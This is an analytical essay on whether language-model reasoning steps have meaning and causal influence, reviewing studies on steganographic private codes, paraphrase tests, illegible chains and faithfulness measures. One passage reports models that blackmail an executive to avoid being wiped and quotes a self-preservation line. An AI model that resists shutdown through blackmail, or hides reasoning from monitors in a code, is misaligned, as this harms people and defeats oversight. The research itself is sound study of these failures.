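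Egan's objection is strongest when the candidate contents always coincide. When they sometimes differ, as the true product and the number people usually write do, experimenters can find out which one the model's success depends on, regardless of which they prefer.

Other pairs of candidates always have the same value. In every multiplication like 17 × 24, the first partial product equals the total minus the second partial product, as 340 is 408 − 68, so no edit could show that the line represents one and not the other. Shea could say that the partial product gives the more direct explanation, and Egan would again call that a preference. A realist might do better to reply that these are two descriptions of one number, so there is no need to choose between them. The realist can't give this reply about the frog, because a small dark thing need not be food.

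Shea also argues that an explanation without content would miss a pattern. An animal may reach the same outcome from many starting points and by many movements. If we explain each case only by its own inputs and muscle movements, we miss what connects them. *Representation in large language models* gives Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Saying that the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it explains all of these cases, whereas a purely physical explanation would be different each time.

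### One number in three wordings

The test suggested in reply to Dretske's soprano, rewording a step without changing its number, also bears on this argument. Suppose a model answers 408 whether its first line is replaced with "340", "three hundred and forty" or "17 × 20 makes 340", and answers 418 if the number in any of these is changed to 350.

A token-by-token account would list every string with the answer that follows it. For three wordings and 100 numbers, the list would have 300 entries, and it would not predict the answer for a wording it left out, such as "34 tens". A description in terms of content needs one sentence: the model adds 68 to the number the line gives. That covers all 300 cases and also predicts 408 for "34 tens". It assumes a way of getting from each wording to a number, but this is the ordinary reading of numerals and number words, which we already need for every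 other problem.

Two of the three wordings in the example contain the digits 340. A rule about those digits would cover both without mentioning a number, so only "three hundred and forty" tests the argument. Even that phrase often appears in text as an equivalent of the digits, so a network could have learned to treat one like the other. "Half of 680" would be a harder test, because people rarely write it in place of 340 and the only obvious thing the two share is the number.

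If a model passed this test too, its behaviour would show a regularity that no list of strings captures. A deflationist such as Egan can accept this. Egan agrees with Shea that explaining each input separately would miss real patterns, but thinks we can group the inputs by the internal structure they lead to. Perhaps all the wordings put the network into the same state just before it adds. We could then explain the answers by citing that state, its causes and effects, and its correlation with the partial product. Saying that the state represents 340 would be a convenient abbreviation of this explanation.

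Shea responds that critics who raise this kind of objection concede everything except the label "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is only about a word because, on Egan's view, the explanation is complete without any mention of content.

Egan's answer depends on finding a shared state, though. The written strings have no common form, so the grouping has to come from inside the network. If each wording led to 408 by a separate route, Egan would have to group them by the number they all map to. That number is a mathematical content, which Egan allows as a useful way to describe a system. A realist could then ask why this mapping correctly predicts the effect of a new wording when most other mappings would not. The natural answer is that the model's processing really responds to the number, and it is hard to see what more Shea would require.

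The three wordings also raise a possible problem for Egan, who is a realist about vehicles but not about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two positions uneasy bedfellows. If we count the wordings as the same vehicle only because they give the same number, we have used their content to decide what the vehicle is. Egan can avoid this by identifying vehicles through their role in the processing, but researchers would then have to find that role in the network, because the written text doesn't show it.

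Shea and Egan would both have to give up the description in terms of content if the wordings had different effects. Suppose a model answered 408 after "340" but 390 after "three hundred and forty". Shea could no longer explain both answers by saying that the model adds 68 to the number in the line, and anyone relying on Egan's gloss would wrongly expect 408 after the second wording.

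## Whether the model reads the words as people do

So far we have assumed that if "340" means anything to a model, it means 340. Levy and colleagues question this in *State over Tokens*. They distinguish the reasoning tokens, which the network takes in, from the reasoning text, which is what people get when they read the same tokens as English. In their view, the tokens hold the state of a computation and can encode it in any form the network can decode. When a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

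### The same numbers, ten too high

Their illustration is a second version of the program that lists the Catalan numbers. The ordinary version follows the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The second version keeps every number on its list 10 too high. Before each calculation it subtracts 10 from all the numbers, then it applies the same rule and adds 10 to the result:

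$$D_n = 10 + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (D_i - 10)(D_{n-1-i} - 10), \qquad D_0 = 11$$

The program's list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. To get the last entry, it subtracts 10 from each earlier one to get 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, calculates 42 as before, and writes 52. It then subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. Someone who read the list literally would think that every entry was wrong and that the program had somehow still reached the right answer.

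The example also shows which experiments could reveal such a code. Raising the fourth number by 1, from 5 to 6 in the first list or from 15 to 16 in the second, changes either program's answer from 42 to 44. Replacing the second list, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, with the true values 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is more informative. The program still subtracts 10, gets −9, −9, −8, −5, 4, and reports 82. By Harding's definition, the shifted numbers didn't misrepresent anything, because correcting them made the answer worse.

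On both Shea's theory and Millikan's, the "15" in the second list would represent 5, since that is the value the program needs and uses. So a reasoning step in a private code would still be a representation, but readers would get its content wrong. The counting tokens, by contrast, seem to have no content for the model. Evidence that a model doesn't rely on the ordinary sense of its steps could point to a private code or to steps with no content.

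### Why the ordinary sense is a good first guess

Levy and colleagues show that a private code is possible, but they also suggest why models might not use one. In the human text that a network learns to predict in pre-training, the text after "17 × 20 = 340" usually uses 340 to mean 340, so a network that treated it as a code for 330 would predict that text badly. A code also requires extra computation, such as the subtracting and adding in the second program. They therefore hypothesize that pre-training may bias models towards storing results in their ordinary sense.

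Later training could weaken the bias, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the steps. The text that would help later passes most might be repetitive, out of order or unreadable, and a neat explanation in English might leave out something those passes need.

Experiments can test the hypothesis by changing a value in the written steps and checking whether the model's later steps follow from the new value. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it to do long multiplication digit by digit, with lines such as "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2", and, in a separate task, to find the route with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They generated up to 100,000 problems of each size and used 90% of them for training. With written steps, the model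 was almost always right. Without them, it began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

The researchers used problems with two four-digit numbers. They replaced one number in the model's steps with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. They counted a trial as a success only if the model gave the answer that a simulation predicted from the altered number. In one case they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7, and it wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result ordinary arithmetic gives with the altered carry.

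The altered value carried through as predicted in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems, or 74%, a considerably lower rate than for the grid problems. About half of the 2,616 failures were shortcuts, mostly where one of the digits was 0 or 1. For example, after an edit to a carry in 7967 × 1000, the model changed the next digit in its working but still wrote the correct product without using the carry, presumably by copying 7967 and adding zeros. In another 767 failures, the model added up its partial products wrongly, so we can't tell how it had read the altered number.

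The words in these steps mattered much less than the numbers. When Zhu and colleagues removed "Calculate", "digit", "carry" and other words from the training examples, so that a line might read "3*8 4 2", the model did at least about as well as before. Only the positions of the 4 and the 2 showed which was the digit and which was the carry. In another version, they replaced groups of digits with a single special token carrying a list of numbers that encoded the value. Accuracy hardly changed on multiplication, but it fell by 9% on one size of grid. This partly supports Levy and colleagues, because the model can store the same value in a form that people can't read.

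This was a small model trained for this experiment on correct long multiplication. Using each written carry as a carry was the best way to predict those examples, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to. The result shows that a network can use written numbers as program variables with their ordinary values, but not that a model in general use does so by default. Zhu and colleagues point out that they tested only one model on two artificial tasks, because intermediate results are hard to pick out in ordinary maths problems.

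Jia and Mu found that when a corrupted step misled Gemma-2-9B, the model tended to repeat the altered words and numbers. This is weaker evidence, but they tested the model as Google released it.

### Training on another maze's reasoning

The best-known evidence against the ordinary sense comes from models that learned from irrelevant steps. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and a correct path. The record came from A\*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the cell that looks most promising. It keeps a list of cells to explore, ordered by

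$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each line of the record gives a cell's coordinates and these two distances, and states whether the algorithm has just added the cell to its list or finished with it. A program can therefore check every line, which nobody can do reliably for pages of English.

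The researchers then shuffled the records among the mazes, so that each "swapped" example had a matching maze and path but a record of a search of a different maze. They also trained models on the mazes and paths alone. Their main model had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so it had never seen human text. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on records written in English sentences.

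All the models in this table learned from mazes made by one method, Wilson's algorithm. The figures are the percentages of test mazes for which they gave a correct path, first on new mazes of the same kind and then on mazes with longer corridors:

| Training examples | Small model, same kind | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, same kind | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
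| Correct record and path | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped record and path | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The small model did about as well with swapped records as with correct ones, and far better than with no records. When the researchers used more open, cave-like mazes for training, the model trained on swapped records did better. It found a path in 95% of cases on a different kind of cave, compared with 62% for the model trained on correct records. The advantage remained when they repeated the training from different random weights. Mixing the two kinds of record was worse than using either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from a consistent pattern in its training data rather than from the meaning of the steps.

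The swapped model didn't learn to search its own maze either. It wrote records that looked like searches of some other maze, and the checking program rejected every one. These records are unlikely to be a private code, at least at this stage. The researchers had paired the training records with mazes at random, so the records contained no information about the maze, and training didn't push the model to include any. On Shea's theory, such a record doesn't represent the model's maze because it doesn't correlate with that maze. If writing the record helped, it must have done so in some other way, perhaps by allowing the network to do more computation.

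After further training that rewarded correct paths, the swapped model solved 99.5% of the familiar mazes, but all its records were still invalid. A private code is harder to rule out here, because the reward could have favoured records that happened to help, and the checking program tests the records only in their ordinary sense.

The model trained on correct records may still have used their meaning, because two models can reach similar accuracy even if only one relies on its record. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training data, which doesn't show whether a trained model uses its record. Testing that would require editing the record while the model is solving a maze, as Zhu and colleagues did with multiplication.

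The records give some indirect evidence. When the model trained on correct records found a path through a familiar kind of maze, 98% of its records were valid from beginning to end. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, the share fell to 52%. A single bad line makes a record invalid, so a model may still have used parts of an invalid record. But about one in six of the searches with no procedural error led to a different path from the one the model then gave. Some of these mismatches could be slips in copying a long path, but in the others the model seems to have ignored the result of its search.

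The results for Qwen3-8B also look different from those for the small model. Swapped records gave no improvement over training on paths alone, whereas correct records raised accuracy on the long corridors from 78% to 99%. Neither kind helped on one type of cave, where training on paths alone did best. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped records still did far better than the untrained model, which solved about 1% of the familiar mazes. But only the comparison with path-only training isolates the effect of the records, and there the content of the records mattered. We would expect this if pre-training on human text favours the ordinary sense, although the two models also differed in size, in the number of training examples and in how the records were written.

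### Meaning as an accident

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use results like these to argue that researchers should stop calling the steps "thoughts" or "reasoning", and that users shouldn't take them as a reason to trust an answer. They accept that steps may sometimes have a readable meaning, but argue that this may be an accident of imitation. Models learn from people's worked solutions, so their steps resemble worked solutions whether or not the network uses them that way.

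Some of their evidence comes from pre-trained models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions after a series of smaller steps. Models trained on incorrect steps followed by correct answers did better than models trained on correct steps. They also cite work in which a smaller model improved substantially after training on solutions full of wrong arithmetic. In another of their studies, the DeepSeek-R1 chains most useful for training smaller models were the ones people found hardest to understand.

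In place of the usual picture, Kambhampati and colleagues propose that we see the steps as additions to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big)$$

Here $\text{LLM}(x)$ is what the model writes after the text $x$, and $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves the task $T$. On this view, training teaches a model to write the extra text that works best for each task, whether or not that text makes sense to anyone. Text can have a strong effect without a readable meaning. For example, some strings of apparent nonsense can get a model to break its safety rules.

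This proposal competes with the ordinary reading less directly than it seems to. The line "17 × 20 = 340" satisfies the inequality if it makes 408 more likely, including when it does so because the network uses 340 as a number.

Their argument about the word "aha" has a similar weakness. DeepSeek presented "aha" in R1's steps as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" marks a change in an internal state, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more input token. But that is true of every token a model writes, including those in "340", and Zhu and colleagues showed that a model can use a written number at its ordinary value in later passes. So the argument can't show that "aha" is meaningless, though it is a fair warning against assuming that the word means what it would from a person.

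The training studies show that a model can improve by learning from steps that are false or about a different problem, so an improvement after training on chains of thought doesn't prove that the model uses their meaning. They don't show whether R1 or Claude reads its own steps in the ordinary sense, which would take tests on the steps those models write.

### Rewording the steps

Rewording the steps is one test of whether the model reads them as people do, because a good paraphrase should destroy any code hidden in the wording or layout but keep the meaning. The paraphrase has to be strict for this to work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), for example, instructs the rewriting model to preserve all the information and the logical order of the steps, and to stop before the final answer.

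Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn the idea into two measures. They record the probability $p$ that a model gives to its answer after its own chain of thought. Then they have GPT-4o-mini reword the chain at about the same length, and record the new probability $p_{\text{para}}$. For the other measure, they replace the chain with an equally long one about an unrelated task, tell the model to produce that kind of text, and record $p_{\text{sub}}$. The measures are

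$$\text{Paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p)}, \qquad \text{Substantivity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_{\text{sub}}}{-(\log p + \log p_{\text{sub}})}$$

Both lie between −1 and 1, and together they separate the three possibilities:

| What the model uses | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary sense of the steps | Near 0 | Positive |
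| A code in the wording | Negative | Positive |
| Only the room that the steps take up | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The formulas exaggerate small changes when a model is almost certain. If rewording lowers the probability of 408 from 0.99 to 0.95, Paraphrasability is −0.67, but a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 gives only −0.27. A strongly negative value therefore does not show that rewording lowered the probability by much. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each model with a baseline.

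They tested the measures on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, that they had fine-tuned to have particular faults. One version wrote its steps in an altered vocabulary, and another wrote about an unrelated task before giving its answer. The problems were puzzles about strings, dates and grids, which another small model solved less than 20% of the time without written steps. Paraphrasability detected the altered vocabulary, though the signal tended to fade later in training, and substantivity detected the irrelevant steps.

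This shows that the measures can detect a fault researchers deliberately created, but not how common such faults are, because Liu and colleagues used the model before this fine-tuning as their healthy baseline. They also warn that irrelevant text may disturb a model simply because it is unlike anything in its training, which would raise Substantivity for the wrong reason.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes experiments at Anthropic that tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, hid information in the form of its reasoning steps. A model could, for example, choose between a bulleted and a numbered list to store one bit of information for later use. The researchers took 10,000 correct chains of thought for maths problems from an early checkpoint of the model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned the base model, which had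 not yet learned to reason this way, on either the original chains or the paraphrases.

The two resulting models had almost the same accuracy on MATH. In a related test, a weaker base model did poorly when trained to answer with no steps or after counting from 1 to 3,000, so room to compute can't explain what the steps contributed. In the discussion below the report, the experimenter estimates that a code in the wording could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, assuming the paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of any such code. Accuracy with and without steps differed by more than 50 points.

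The paraphrases didn't always keep the original meaning. In one chain, the model wrote that it had been making the problem too complicated, and the paraphrase was "This is wrong." If changes like this were common, the result suggests that the exact content of such remarks doesn't matter much either.

A code could have escaped this test in several ways. One commenter points out that a paraphraser that turned every numbered list into a bulleted one would preserve the distinction in a new form. Both models the researchers compared were also newly trained, so a code too subtle to learn from 10,000 examples would have made no difference to either. A code in the meaning of the sentences, in which one true remark secretly stood for another, could survive any good paraphrase.

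A more direct test would be to paraphrase the steps while the model is still writing them, so that it always continues from wording that isn't its own. An exploratory version of this lowered performance, but the experimenter had to cut the text into chunks and had found that chunking alone lowers performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also from early 2025. Kambhampati and colleagues expect any readable meaning to fade as developers reward answers more heavily, so the experiment would be worth repeating on newer models.

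Another way to look for a code is to give one model the steps another model wrote, since a model with its own code should do best with its own steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped steps between two training checkpoints of one model and found no such advantage, but both checkpoints could solve nearly all of the problems without any steps.

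### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some models in general use write steps that have no clear ordinary meaning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models and finds that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their steps before giving a clear answer. Claude models' steps were easier to read. When the researchers cut off the reasoning where it fell below a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts contribute to the answer.

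We would expect this pattern from a private code, but there are simpler explanations. The deleted text may have included ordinary intermediate results among the odd words, and deleting it also left the model with fewer tokens to compute with. Rewording the text can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what a faithful paraphrase of nonsense would be. Experimenters could instead remove the odd words, keep the readable numbers and see whether the answers change.

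The amount of unreadable text also seems to depend on how a company runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment on a set of science questions, using the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 in the original study to 2.30, and no chain scored above 5, whereas 29% had scored above 7 originally. Much of the odd text in the original study was therefore probably a side effect of how the first host ran R1, rather than a language that R1 needed for its reasoning.

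## Whether a step that changes nothing is unused

Changing a step can leave the answer the same even if the model uses that step, because the model may also get the same number from another source. Suppose an experimenter changes "17 × 20 = 340" to "17 × 20 = 350" and the model still answers 408. The model may have read the line and also worked out 17 × 20 again from the question, which is still at the top of the text. Or it may have taken 340 from a second copy further down, in "340 + 68 = 408".

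Philosophers know this problem from the study of causation. In a case of overdetermination, two people throw bricks that hit a window at the same moment, and either brick would have broken it alone. If either brick had been missing, the window would still have broken, so a simple "what if" test implies that neither brick broke it. In preemption, only one of the candidates is a cause. For example, your washing dries because you hung it out, even though someone else would have done so if you hadn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that doubts about preemption led David Lewis to revise his 1973 theory, the best-known counterfactual theory, quite radically.

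If we apply this to the line about 340, at least three situations would give the experimenter the same result:

- The model takes 340 from the line and also recomputes it, and both contribute to the answer (overdetermination).
- The model takes 340 from the line, and would recompute it only if the line were missing or looked wrong (preemption).
- The model recomputes 340 in any case, and nothing draws on the line.

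Only in the last case is the line unused. Shea's test for content has the same gap when a system has a backup.

The natural remedy is to disable the backup. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose an analysis of causation that covers both overdetermination and preemption. Roughly, we set aside whatever already guarantees the effect and ask whether the candidate cause would then produce it. If we set aside the second brick, the first counts as a cause. For a reasoning step, we would remove the other sources of 340 and see whether the model can still get 408 from the line. The True-Thinking Score partly does this by including a test with the earlier lines altered, but it leaves the question intact, so the model can still recompute from it.

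Anyone who claims that a step is used but redundant needs evidence of this sort. Otherwise they could explain away every negative result, and no experiment could show that a step was unused.

### Repetition and ideas that come back

Reasoning models repeat themselves. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models gave a trial answer after each reasoning step. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final answer, and the models used many of those tokens to recheck, rephrase and rederive the same result.

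*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes a chain of 86 steps in which a judge model could recover the answer from the first step alone. In the other 85, the reasoning model derived the answer again in a dozen ways and questioned whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. By contrast, the judge couldn't recover the answer from any shortened version of a 45-step chain about converting between number bases. In a third chain, of 141 steps, the first step only set up a counting calculation, but the judge could still recover the answer from it, presumably by doing the rest of the calculation itself. The reasoning model might have been able to do that too, which is the difficulty with the line about 340.

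Deleting a step may not even keep its content out of the chain. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that models often bring a deleted idea back later. In their scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe the model that afternoon and that the executive is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 chains that led to blackmail and resampled them 100 times from each sentence. All types of sentence seemed about equally important by the ordinary measure, which compares outcomes after the original sentence with outcomes after a different one.

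They then deleted each idea repeatedly until it stayed away, and called the number of deletions its resilience. Their revised measure uses only continuations in which nothing resembling the original sentence $S_i$ appears at any later position $j$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence, $A'$ is the outcome without it, and $T_j$ is the new sentence at position $j$. Plans now stood out as important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after one to four deletions and had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003).

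This is much better evidence that a step is unused than a single deletion is, because the idea had no chance to return. The result for plans is less clear. Continuations in which no blackmail plan ever appears would mostly have led to a different outcome anyway, so selecting them may exaggerate the effect of the original plan. Macar and colleagues also warn that a model could act to preserve itself without writing anything about it.

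### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each chain after every sentence, closed the reasoning and made the model answer. Let $p_i$ be its confidence after $i$ sentences, which they measured by the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise:

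$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The rise in confidence is usually sudden. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest rise in the same chain. Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, often reached its boundary after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the problem set, while gpt-oss-20b reached its own after 43% to 68%. In every chain, the model's confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with all of it.

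These percentages exclude some chains. Scalena and colleagues dropped chains where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped chains in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, which happened in 57% of Gemma's chains on the AIME competition. This selection makes the boundary easier to study, but the percentages may not hold for reasoning in general.

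They call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", a word philosophers use for something that has causes but no effects. To test this, they altered a share of the numbers on one side of the boundary by up to 5 in either direction and asked gpt-oss-20b for its answer again. The table gives the percentage of runs on AIME problems in which it kept its original answer:

| Numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
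|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The comparison favours their conclusion because the two conditions keep different amounts of text. When they altered numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, so no later lines could compensate. When they altered numbers after the boundary, they kept the whole chain, and its intact first part was already enough to produce the answer. We would expect a large difference even if the model relied equally on both parts. A fairer test would alter the first part and leave the rest in place.

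The last figure in the table is also hard to reconcile with the word "epiphenomenal". When half the later numbers were altered, the model changed its answer in 28% of runs, even though the part that was enough for the original answer was untouched. In some of these runs, the model may have restated its answer later and then copied the altered version. In others, the altered calculations may have conflicted with the earlier result. In both cases, the model was reading text it did not need to reach its original answer.

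Scalena and colleagues caution against treating the later steps as useless. Their method measures only the answer a model gives when forced to stop, and being forced may make the model commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept considering.

### Self-advantage

The method in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* lets the model keep reasoning. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that it will reach its original final answer if it continues from the text $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same probability once step $a$ has been added. The step's self-advantage is the difference:

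$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The researchers estimated each probability from 50 continuations. Comparing two estimates can easily miss changes smaller than about 0.28, so they pooled neighbouring steps with similar values. They counted a step as consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 0.1. In a small Qwen model, only about 2% of steps met this standard with long reasoning mode off, and fewer did with it on.

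In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first suggested an error in the problem setup and made no difference to the final answer. The second suggested an error in one point's coordinates, which did have the wrong sign, and it raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

A step can have almost no self-advantage and still be needed. The paper's example is a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from every point in its reasoning. Each step may be essential, but the model was always going to write it. An appendix derives how self-advantage relates to the difference between writing the step and writing something else:

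$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ next, and LOO stands for "leave one out".

Suppose a model writes "17 × 20 = 340" as its next line 98% of the time. It reaches 408 in 99% of cases after that line and in only 19% after any other. Before the line is written, the probability of reaching 408 is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.19 = 0.974. Writing the line raises this to 0.99, so its self-advantage is only 0.016. Dividing that by 0.02, the probability of a different line, gives 0.80, the difference the line makes compared with the alternatives. The researchers didn't use this second measure in their experiments because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different.

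For the same reason, one of their conclusions is too strong. With long reasoning switched on, the share of responses in which Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to succeed from its first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that more of the problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the probability at the first step includes the effect of everything the model will go on to write, so it can be high even if the model needs those later steps to solve the problem.

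The researchers also gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal anecdotes and asked whether the author had been in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. Even a step that mentioned the expert could have no self-advantage, although the expert's opinion did influence the answer, because that opinion was already in the prompt and could have its effect without the step.

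Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of that chain, and let it continue. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

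So the reasoning text could pass on the hint's influence even when the hint was gone. The two experiments used different models and questions, and the chains in the second never mentioned the hint. Together, though, they show why a step with no self-advantage can still be used. The gradual rise also means that many sentences can contribute to an answer without any of them having a large effect.

### Predicting importance from the text

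*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also tests whether other models can identify the consequential steps by reading. These judge models were given the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to be rated. Even the best untrained judge scored only one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Training helped, mainly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the top 0.5% of steps as ranked by the stronger trained models, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. The difference may partly reflect an easy clue, since the consequential step in a wrong response is often the line that states the final answer.

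The poor results are less surprising because self-advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point, and the text doesn't show those alternatives. A judge could fully understand what "17 × 20 = 340" contributes to the calculation without knowing how often the model would have written something else.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler method that also works on models whose internals are secret. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. The share of sentences whose removal changed the answer is the necessity of the reasoning, and the share that led to the same answer when shown alone is its sufficiency. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks and also compared accuracy with and without written reasoning, which gave them three classes:

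| Class | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Necessity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Over 20 points | Over 20% | Nemotron-Ultra on grade-school maths: 43 points, 89% |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | Kimi-K2.5 on grade-school maths: 94 points, 1% |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less | DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews: −1 point, 11% |

The paper concludes that in the scaffolding class, the structure of the reasoning helps but the content of particular steps doesn't matter. But a model that used every number it wrote could also fall into this class if it wrote each number twice. For example, if someone removes "17 × 20 = 340", the line "340 + 68 = 408" still contains both 340 and the answer. The test prompt also repeats the original question, so the model can recompute anything missing.

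Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a calculation. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity should be at most $1/k$. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, and they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality gives $k \le 1{,}000$, which is a maximum number of routes, not a minimum. Two routes would be enough to make necessity zero if each leads to the answer by itself, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact.

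Some of the measurements also look wrong. On film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, and the review was still in the prompt. Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% of these reviews right when asked for an immediate answer, and 0% when they tried other prompt formats. Most likely, many of the prompts produced no usable answer, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the token limit. If so, the large gains from reasoning and the high necessity scores may partly be measurement errors.

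Their experiment on cues is more informative about redundancy. They wrote 100 examples of each of four kinds of task and measured necessity, in percent:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with one cue | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Review with conflicting cues | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Three independent features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Chain of arithmetic | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

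Basu and Chakraborty report that conflicting cues gave the highest necessity for the first three models, but GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on the last two tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 also failed almost completely on film reviews when it had to answer immediately, so its scores may have the same problem as Kimi's. The reliable result is the increase in necessity from one cue to conflicting cues in the other three models.

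Removing a reasoning step changes the answer more often when the cues conflict. They conclude that conflicting cues make models reason genuinely, but redundancy explains the increase just as well. If a review only calls the acting terrible, every step probably repeats the same judgement, so any one of them can be removed without changing the answer. If the review also calls the story beautiful, some steps favor a positive answer and others a negative one, so removing one can change the result. The model could be relying on its steps to the same degree in both cases.

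### How the tests disagree

Truncation, perturbation and resampling ask different questions, so they can disagree about the same chain. Suppose a small model can rarely multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything down. It writes the five lines below and answers 408. The figures are invented:

| Line | Truncation | Perturbation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Split 24 into 20 and 4" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
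| "17 × 20 = 340" | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "17 × 4 = 68" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "340 + 68 = 408" | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| "Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17" | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

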